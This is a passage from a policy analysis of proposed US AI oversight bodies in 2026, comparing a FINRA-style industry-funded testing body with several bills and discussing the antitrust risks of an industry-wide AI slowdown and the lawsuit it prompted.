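On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and the SEC supervises it and must approve its rules. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

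*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes Hassabis's version, in which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

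Industry money could solve the budget problem that limits CAISSI, but it could also give companies influence over their examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.

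The comparison with rating agencies is slightly unfair to Hassabis's plan, because AI companies would have only one testing body. A company that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, as drivers in New York could take their cars to a more lenient garage. AI companies could still press together for lenient standards or, while taking part was voluntary, threaten to withhold money and access. The risk of shopping for leniency is greater under the July FRONTIER text, which would let each developer choose its own verifier. Its safeguards are licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from congressional auditors on whether the verifiers remain independent.

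Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money away from the decisions that matter most. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and organizations with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Companies would have to commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would address the main threats to the oversight body's independence, but it does not settle who could order a company to stop. Testing science is also immature, so even an independent body could mistakenly approve a dangerous model.

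| Proposal | Who would set safety rules | Who would test | Who could block a model | Main protection for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, without binding safety standards | Private verifiers, which companies hire under the July text | Commerce secretary | Outside checks and emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Binding standards and liability |
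| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The new regulator, by withholding approval | No release without approval |
| FINRA-style body | The body, under government supervision | The body, with industry money | Nobody at first; later, release would depend on taking part | Early access to models |

### When slowing down together may be illegal

US courts and antitrust agencies, not these bodies, decide under competition law whether AI companies may cooperate on safety. The question became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models.

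On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If rivals agree to hold back better products, customers lose the benefit of competition, much as they do when rivals fix prices.

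The case depends on whether there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to prove one. A company may slow down because it fears its own models, even if it expects others to follow. But if a company publicly invites others to slow down and a rival accepts, that looks more like an agreement than two separate decisions do. Safety alone would not excuse the companies, given the Court's ruling against the engineers who refused to compete on price. The president's approval would not necessarily protect them either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Court held that officials' knowledge of an illegal scheme did not make it legal.

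Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of work in mind. Companies can usually share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without much legal risk, but jointly promising to delay products is far riskier.

Under a waiver, companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices, or to agree on standards that only the largest could afford to meet. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Regulators could tell companies which exchanges are safe, but their guidance would not bind a court hearing a private lawsuit.

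The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies in an emergency and supervise their meetings. Companies that follow an agreement's terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A regulator could also remove much of the problem by ordering the slowdown itself. If CAISI used the SAFE AI Act to limit the growth of every developer's models, each company would be following the law rather than its rivals. Competition would still suffer, but public officials would decide how much of it to give up for safety, and a court could review their decision.

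### Choices by governments or neglect by agencies

So far, most of the setbacks for safety at these bodies have come from the politicians who oversee them. European lawmakers voted to delay the high-risk rules, Governor Hochul negotiated away New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous models, and South Korea's government announced a pause on fines. These decisions are open to objection, but they don't show that an agency neglected one duty because it was distracted by another.

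The US centre is harder to judge. Congress set its small budget, Lutnick rewrote its mission, and the administration removed one director and has not found a permanent successor for another. Its attention to DeepSeek also followed an instruction in Trump's AI plan of July 2025 to evaluate Chinese models. The centre did not choose any of this by itself, but it all happened under a department responsible for both testing AI and promoting it, so the mix of goals may have affected the department's leaders even if not the testers.

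Publication may have ended because officials wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. The centre may have lacked the staff to finish reports after losing its director and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Or its findings may have become too sensitive, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Unflattering reports on Chinese models would have served American companies, so if those stopped too, a staff shortage or a need for secrecy becomes more likely. Officials could help settle the question by giving Congress the unpublished reports in confidence, with the reason for withholding each one.
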